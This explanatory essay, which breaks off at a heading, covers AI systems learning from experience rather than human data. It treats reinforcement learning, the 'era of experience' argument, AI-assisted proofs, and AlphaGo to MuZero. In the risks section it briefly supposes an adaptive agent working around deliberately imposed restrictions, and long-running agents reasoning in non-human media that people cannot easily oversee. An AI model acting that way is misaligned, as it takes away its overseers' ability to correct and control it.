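# AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data, and what happens to human concepts and norms

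## What human data contributes to a trained AI system

Most AI systems of the 2020s began by imitating people. The neural network behind a chatbot first learns to predict text that people wrote, and its developers then refine it with people's examples and judgements. Another line of research tries to do without much of this human data. A system acts, observes what happens and adjusts, as a chess program can improve by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton, two long-standing researchers in the field, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the most capable systems will come to learn mainly from such experience. It is an open question whether those systems would still use human concepts, reason in readable language and keep to human norms. The answer depends partly on what human data does for the systems trained on it.

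Human data here means text, demonstrations, game records and judgements that people produce and developers use in training. Experience means data that a system generates itself by acting in an environment and observing the result. Sutton makes the same distinction in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. He describes experience as the stream of sensations and actions in an agent's ordinary interaction with the world, and contrasts it with the special training data that a system needs to learn from labelled examples.

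### Learning from a reward

Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 times 6. For simplicity, suppose the model has only two possible replies, 102 (right) and 112 (wrong), and gives each half the time. The rule that assigns those probabilities is the model's *policy*. A Go program's policy assigns probabilities to moves.

A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. In this example, it could be 1 for "102" and 0 for "112". In Go, it is usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. A *value function* estimates how much reward to expect from a given point onwards. At the start of the sum, the value is 0.5. If the model writes out its working and reaches "60 + 42 =", the value might be 0.95, since little can still go wrong. Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that the value of a state depends on the agent's policy, so the same line would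 have a lower value for a model that often makes mistakes in addition.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error to obtain more reward. Suppose a model is given a multiplication question whose answer is 102. The model answers it many times, a program scores the answers, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. After some rounds, the model may reply "102" nine times in ten. A person had to supply the correct answer, but nobody showed the model how to multiply.

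The two sensible candidates also depend on human data, because they come from *pretraining*, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) builds on a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. After that much text, a model given a sum answers with a number, often the right one. Many developers follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a smaller set of good replies.

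An answer key does not help with every quality people care about. "102" and "102, because ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42" are both correct answers to 17 × 6, but a pupil would probably prefer the second. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies like these, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Starting from the fine-tuned model, RL then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the reward model as a stand-in for the people.

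It is useful to have a measure of how far such training has moved a policy. The usual one is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines for two probability distributions P and Q as the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). Let Q be the original policy, with its even split, and P the trained one, at 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms:

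0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

If training had changed nothing, both logarithms and their total would be zero. If the original model had replied "102" only once in a hundred times, the measure for the same trained policy would be 3.82, about ten times as large. The measure therefore grows steeply when a model starts doing something it almost never did before. Swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.51, so the measure depends on direction and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the new policy close to the old one.

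### Four routes for human information

In the multiplication example, human information came from the text behind the candidate answers, from the 102, and from the decision to ask about multiplication. This section separates four ways human information gets into a trained system.

Training data is the most visible human contribution. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, started from 30 million positions from games on a server where people play one another. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict the human player's next move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. For language models, human text has since become harder to separate from machine text. DeepSeek's researchers found that some of the web pages they had collected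 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Human input also reaches a system through its reward. In RLHF, the reward indirectly reflects people's preferences. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from pretraining to RL, a fixed rule compared each mathematical answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. In Go, the rules determine the winner, but people still have to choose the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which saw no human games. They used Tromp-Taylor scoring because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

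People also choose the tasks and the environment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and thousands more questions in programming and logic. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them, so what the model practised depended partly on what was easy to mark. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own exercises, but they still chose Python as the programming language, fixed three types of exercise, and excluded programs whose output varies from run to run. They also supplied one seed program, which returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it.

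Human knowledge also enters a system through its built-in structure, the route that people most easily overlook. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero started with the complete rules, including which moves are legal, the scoring method, an input shaped like the 19 × 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. It also had a tree search, a procedure for exploring possible continuations before choosing a move. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions also had a few hand-engineered features of the position.

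The AlphaGo Zero team described their program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Marcus (2018), disputes this. Marcus treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three categories, but AlphaGo Zero had something in each. He contrasts it with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which was given no rules or search, only the pixels, the score and the joystick. Marcus infers that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, and that AlphaGo Zero's strength came partly from its extra structure. He cites no experiment for this, only his suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and failed.

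Marcus is largely right on the facts, and the team's own list supports him. But a system can have structure that people designed without resembling people. Marcus himself doubts that humans have anything like AlphaGo Zero's tree search innately. A system is more likely to pick up human concepts from thirty million human positions, which reflect the moves people prefer, than from a search procedure, which reflects no such preferences.

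The table below compares six systems across the four routes. "Partly" means people set a rule or an outer limit and left the rest to the machine.

| System | Training data | Reward | Tasks and environment | Built-in structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes: 30 million positions from human games | Partly: win or loss under the rules | Yes: one human game | Yes: rules, tree search, hand-engineered features |
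| AlphaGo Zero | No | Partly: win or loss under the rules | Yes: one human game | Yes: rules, tree search, board shape and symmetries |
| RLHF chat model | Yes: human text and example replies | Yes: people's preferences | Yes: requests of the kind people make | Partly: general network design |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes: web pages and e-books, but no fine-tuning examples | Yes: reference answers and program tests | Yes: exam, competition and similar questions | Partly: general network design, a template for replies |
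| Absolute Zero | Yes: through a pretrained Qwen or Llama model | Partly: Python's output and a scoring rule | Partly: three exercise types, one seed program | Partly: general network design, prompts |
| Hypothetical agent with no pretraining | No | Partly: people pick what to measure | Partly: people pick where it acts | Partly: general network design, a learning algorithm |

The word "zero" means something different in each name. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the worked examples of supervised fine-tuning but kept the pretraining text and the human questions. Absolute Zero also dropped the human questions but kept the pretrained model. Systems described as "without human data" therefore differ in how much human data they leave out, and which kinds. Only the hypothetical agent has no plain "Yes" in its row, and people have made choices even there.

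### What a human prior supplies

Researchers use the term "human prior" for the tendencies towards human-like behaviour, concepts and language that a system gets from human data before it learns from reward.

The prior gives a system some competence to start from. When its RL began, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve 15.6% of the problems in the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition. In Go, a network trained on human games played better at first than the self-taught one, which overtook it within a day. How much a system gains from RL also seems to depend on where it starts. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the average coding and mathematics score of a Qwen programming model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) by 10.2 points, but raised that of a Llama model with 8 billion by only 3.2. The two models are nearly the same size, so much of the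 difference probably comes from their pretraining, though they differ in other ways too. Within the Qwen family, the gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

Competence matters so much because learning by trial and error requires occasional successes. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 16 attempts at each question. If a model gets a question right 15% of the time, it has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, which gives RL something to reinforce. A program that typed three characters at random from a keyboard of 50 would produce "102" once in 125,000 tries on average, and until it did, every attempt would earn the same reward of zero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that pretraining equips the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which RL can select the good ones. Silver and Sutton similarly write that strong priors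 from human data made the field less reliant on exploration methods.

A policy learned from human data can help a system explore even after the system has a stronger one. AlphaGo had one policy that imitated people and another that reinforcement learning (RL) had improved. The improved policy won more than 80% of the games between them, but the imitating policy worked better in the tree search. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

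Human data also gives a system a vocabulary that it shares with its users. AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of its chance of winning, but nothing in its training connects these outputs to words. A pretrained language model uses "triangle" much as its readers do because it learned the word from text that people wrote for each other. The influence of human text is also visible in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data.

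A model's default behavior also comes from human data. When working through a problem, DeepSeek-R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether. It was rewarded only for correct answers and the format of its replies, so this habit most likely comes from mathematical prose, where "we" is customary. DeepSeek later steered the released model, DeepSeek-R1, towards "I" because it believed users find this more engaging. More important habits, such as answering the question asked, presumably also come from human writing, as do some bad habits, since people lie and quarrel in writing too.

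An agent with no pretraining would start without any of this, but it could still interact with people. Silver and Sutton caution in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. An assistant that suggests a recipe and then hears from the user whether the cake was tasty also learns from people through experience, since the user's verdict is both a human judgement and a consequence of the assistant's suggestion. Such an agent could learn a great deal about people from their reactions to its own behaviour, whereas a pretrained model starts with trillions of words that people mostly wrote for one another. A household dog learns its owners' routines and some of their words from experience alone, but it does not learn to talk.

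## The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton accept that human data gives a system broad competence. Their chapter, which appeared in April 2025, is about how AI gets beyond that. The argument has three premises:

- In mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
- A system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond them in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies are missing from the existing record.
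- A new source of data has to improve as the system does, and any fixed method of generating data soon falls behind.

They conclude that systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience, which will eventually exceed human data in scale and quality. Human data can still provide a starting point. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, one of their examples, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

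The data has to keep improving as the model does. Once a model correctly answers every multiplication question in a fixed set, each attempt earns the same reward, so reinforcement learning on those questions no longer improves it. A chess program that plays copies of itself avoids this problem because its opponent gets stronger too.

A model that imitates people can still do better than the typical person. Suppose 70% of the people who answer some question online get it right. A model that copies them faithfully is right 70% of the time, but if it always picks its most probable answer, it is right every time. A model trained on many sources can also combine facts that no single person knows. But if 70% of people give the same wrong answer, always picking the most probable answer makes the model wrong every time, and nothing in the training text corrects it.

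Silver and Sutton illustrate this with history. A system that learned physics from people 5,000 years ago might have explained the world through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each view by running experiments. The example supports the need for experiments more than it supports dropping human data, because the people who overturned Newton had learned his physics first.

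### The agents they expect

Chat models mostly work within short conversations and carry little from one to the next. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn instead from streams of experience that last months or years. To prepare a pupil for an exam in June, a language tutor of this kind might set an exercise that the pupil fails today.

They also expect agents to have grounded actions and observations. Besides exchanging text with a person, an agent would run code, read sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory, and then observe the results.

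The agent's rewards would also be grounded, meaning that they measure an action's consequences rather than a person's opinion of it beforehand. An expert can rate a fitness plan before anyone tries it, but the user's resting heart rate a month later is better evidence of whether it works. Measuring results might also show that a plan the expert would have rated poorly works. Users would help decide which measurements count.

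Finally, agents would reason in ways that are not human. A language model that writes notes to itself can in principle carry out any computation, but Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for this. They suggest that an agent could discover a more efficient one, perhaps using symbols or continuous numbers. It could also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant would predict how going there might affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

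These features don't have to arrive together. An agent could have sensors, grounded rewards and years of experience and still think in English.

The chapter places such agents in the third of three eras and sketches a curve of how much of the field's effort goes into RL. In the era of simulation, RL systems mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft, but they did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended world. In the era of human data, AI systems became broader, and much of the field set aside RL from experience. Silver and Sutton think this shift lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. The era of experience is supposed to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

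### The conceded risks and the physical brake

Silver and Sutton concede that these agents would increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene with an agent that pursues a goal by itself for months than with a chatbot that stops after each reply. A system that moves away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. They see the agent's ability to adapt as an offsetting benefit, since it could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, or learn to work around broken hardware. The hardware example is only partly reassuring, because an agent with that skill might also work around a restriction that someone had imposed on purpose.

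They also suggest that the physical world may slow AI self-improvement. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however good the AI that designed the drug. Running many copies of an agent only partly helps. Ten thousand health assistants with one user each would collect more than 800 years of experience in a month, but none would have seen what its advice does after a year.

AI research depends much less on such waiting, because most of its experiments run on computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own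 research work probably explained most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Another possible explanation is that each company sped up when it began large-scale RL on reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still growing in late 2026, points out that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If RL was the cause, less of the acceleration could be attributed to AI researchers. But this wouldn't restore the case for a physical brake, since this kind of RL also runs on computers.

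Computing power is a more plausible constraint. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Physical limits probably do slow an agent that has to learn medicine from patients, but they have much less effect on improvements to the software that the agent runs on.

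### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea, and they differ on how much human data to give up.

Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. The British government is also an investor, through Sovereign AI (2026), which gives start-ups access to national supercomputers. Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner". Huang and Lin, writing as investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say he plans for it to discover everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, without pretraining or imitation.

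In September 2026 six people joined Silver as cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues. Junhyuk Oh runs reinforcement learning and was among the first to use AI to discover new algorithms for it. Wojciech Czarnecki, who has worked on agents that learn to cooperate and compete, oversees the science team. Kahn takes Oh's arrival as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research.

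The superlearner is meant to learn more without human data than Silver's earlier systems did. AlphaGo Zero had only one game to learn, and AlphaProof covered a broader subject but started from human proofs. Neither had to discover language, which a system without pretraining would have to do to explain itself.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they complain mainly that a language model's parameters, or weights, stop changing once the model is in use. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining, as long as learning continues afterwards.

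The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that adjusts all its weights to fit one new example damages what it already knew. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most of them barely move, and continually adding new units with random weights that the network can use to learn. Javed doubts that this would work on an existing model, so Oak Lab would have to train a new one with these methods from the start.

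Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data (training data that a program or another model generates), the industry's usual answer to a shortage of human text. Sutton calls it "a big mistake". Javed argues that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is any good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right examples. Sutton adds that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, which includes other people's minds. This reflects what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need updating.

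Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to repair those simulations whenever they failed to match real driving. He and Sutton would rather have an agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

This is a good argument against data that depends on human designers, but it is less convincing against synthetic data in general. If AI systems take over designing and testing the data, people will no longer be the bottleneck, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already taking over some research work. The objection may also apply to Silver's company, because somebody has to build what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach" the superlearner.

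### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from supervised learning alone was demonstrably slowing, and they took this as a sign that human data was nearing its limit. OpenAI released figures in November 2026 that can be used to check this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) discloses how well successive OpenAI models predicted text after pretraining and before any RL.

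The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all the words. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction.

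OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year after.

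The slowdown Silver and Sutton described was real when they wrote, at least at OpenAI, but it did not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart, though the larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

The reason for the stall matters more to their argument than the stall itself. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On that account, the stall was an engineering problem and had little to do with a shortage of text. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens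 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though he doubts this. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has published a curve for Anthropic's models that also shows loss falling over time.

A falling loss does not show whether the supply of human text is running out, because developers may have found more of it, learned more from the same amount, or added text written by models. The figures do show that a limited supply does not necessarily lead to a lasting slowdown. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

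There is also good evidence that RL adds a great deal on top of pretraining. Lorica points to GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

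RL may not account for all of that half. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to RL. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that models also began to use more computing power per answer and to write out their reasoning in the same few months.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

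Silver and Sutton gave new theorems as one of their examples of knowledge that human data cannot contain. AI systems produced many of them in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, in September and released more than 700 results at once in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

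Alpöge's own part was substantial. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Models like Claude also learn to solve problems through RL, as Kaplan notes, so these results don't refute the claim that imitation has a ceiling. If anything, the proofs fit the case for RL, because a proof checker accepts any valid argument, whether or not a person has thought of it before. A model that learns from its feedback is therefore not limited to what people already know.

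They do count against the stronger claim behind Ineffable's plan, that a system has to do without human pretraining to get past human knowledge. Training on human mathematics did not stop these models from going beyond it, and probably helped them. It is harder to say how much RL contributed. OpenAI's results came in the same year as its pretraining gains, so better prediction of human text may have contributed a good deal. A fair test would give the same problems, computing power and human guidance to the same model before and after RL, and to an RL system that had never seen human text.

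Training on human data evidently does not guarantee results that people understand. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, yet it worked with Alpöge to produce the Riemann proof, which people can check by machine but cannot yet follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

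Mathematics is a favourable case for RL, however, partly because, as Sutton says of both mathematics and Go, the rules for getting from one state to the next are known in advance. An agent in the physical world would have to learn them, and he sees no good example yet of a system that learns such a model and then plans with it. Williams also concedes that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A health assistant can't check its advice within seconds the way a system proving theorems can check a proof with Lean.

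## Self-play from AlphaGo to MuZero

Years before AI systems learned from computer-checked proofs, DeepMind trained programs on the results of board games, which a computer can check just as easily. Between 2016 and 2019 it published AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each needing less human help than the one before.

### AlphaGo's mixture of human games and self-play

DeepMind used RL to train AlphaGo's stronger policy, starting from a copy of the policy that imitated people. The new policy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

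AlphaGo began with human data, but it needed self-play to get enough independent examples for its value network, which predicted who would win from a given position. When trained on human games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore had the improved policy play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on these positions, the network's two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

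During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the human-imitating network to suggest moves. It evaluated each resulting position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played from that position to the end. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

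AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts as well as the human games. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the value, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The network's weights started out random, so at first both outputs were meaningless.

The program improves on them by searching. Before each move in training it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and plays imaginary moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every position s along the way, it chooses the move a with the highest

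Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after playing a.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to a.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, and Σ N(s,b) is the total over all legal moves b.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

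Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 12 times with an average value of 0.1, and B four times with an average of 0.4. With c set to 1, the scores are:

A: 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/13 = 0.35

B: 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.56

The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network assigned A four times the probability. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. If the new value is 0.6, B's average rises to (4 × 0.4 + 0.6)/5 = 0.44.

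After the simulations, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities, written π. If A ended with 160 visits and B with 1,440, π would be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in these proportions, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the most visited move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules then determine the winner.

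Training brings the network's outputs closer to what the search and the game revealed. It reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

z is the result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over all moves a, and p(a) is the network's probability for each. θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant (0.0001) that discourages large weights. The middle term is the KL divergence between π and p plus an amount that training cannot change, so it is smallest when p equals π.

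In the example, suppose the network had predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win. Leaving out the last term, the loss is

(1 − 0.2)² − (0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.9 × ln 0.2) = 0.64 + 1.47 = 2.11

Real training changes the network's weights, using 2,048 positions at a time, but the effect is easier to see if we imagine changing the outputs directly, with a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to v is −2 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.6, so v rises by 0.16, to 0.36. The network also computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p − π, which is 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, so A's score falls by 0.07 and B's rises by 0.07. This changes the probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to about 0.78 and 0.22. Together, the changes to v and the probabilities reduce the loss from 2.11 to 1.78.

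The next search from a similar position begins with slightly better guesses, so it wastes fewer simulations and produces a better target for the next round of training. Training also uses the game's result, z, because without it the network would only learn to match a search that depends on its own estimates.

Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger in matches. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final version scored 5,185 with search. Without search, playing only its network's most probable move, it scored 3,055.

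### Did human games help or hurt?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the exact version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

This result shows that a program can master Go without human games, but not how much human games had limited AlphaGo, because DeepMind also changed other things. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A large part of the improvement therefore came from better network design.

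AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. In January 2017, Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11. This result still doesn't isolate the effect of human data, since Master also kept rollouts and the older hand-engineered features.

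DeepMind also trained a control network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, solely to imitate human games. The control predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games that neither network had trained on, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. The control remained the better predictor even after AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The figures support a milder version of this, because a program that had never seen a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time. The larger network, trained for 40 days, matched it slightly more often, at 51.3%. Strong players, human or machine, probably have to find many of the same moves. The experiment does show that copying human moves more accurately is a different goal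 from winning.

### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero still had some features that suited only Go. For example, it trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, which would not work in chess because pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped this step and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

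AlphaZero also simplified training. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network could generate training games only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero updated a single network continuously. It also used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that the amount of random exploration depended on each game's typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero played 100 games against a champion program in each field:

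| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million |

The Go result slightly overstates AlphaZero's advantage, because AlphaZero had trained on four times as many games as its opponent. The chess result is more informative. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had helped to design, and examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second, but its network directed the search to more promising ones.

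More self-play also corrected AlphaGo's "delusions", Silver's term for positions that it persistently misjudged. DeepMind collected 100 of them, and Silver reports in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that AlphaZero judged every one correctly, without any training aimed at them.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game-playing program could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. Silver acknowledged this limit in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), saying that a human player doesn't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play a game when someone changes its rules.

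### MuZero and the rules during search

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to plan ahead. Its search used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). MuZero replaced all of this with a model it learned from experience.

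The first part of MuZero's network converts the recent positions into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. A second part takes the hidden state and an imagined move, computes the next hidden state, and predicts any immediate reward. A third part gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search then works much as before, but it moves between hidden states instead of board positions.

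DeepMind trained this model on stretches of games that MuZero had played. Given a real position and the next five moves, the model learned to predict the search probabilities, the rewards and the eventual result. Training did not require its hidden states to match the real board, so MuZero could represent the game in any way that led to good predictions, including ways that no person would recognise.

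MuZero could not play an illegal move because it chose from a list of legal moves for the current position. Deeper in the search it had no such list and could consider illegal moves, but the network soon learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its training games. The search could also continue past the end of a game, where the network learned to keep predicting the same result.

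MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best learning system in 42 of them. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to 100 times as much thinking time as in training. In the Atari games, more thinking stopped helping after about 100 simulations, probably because its model's predictions were less accurate than in Go.

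Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules. This is true of its planning, but it trained in software that enforced the rules and provided the results. In its main Atari runs, MuZero trained for 12 hours on 20 billion frames of each game, equal to more than ten years of play at normal speed.

### Why self-play from nothing worked

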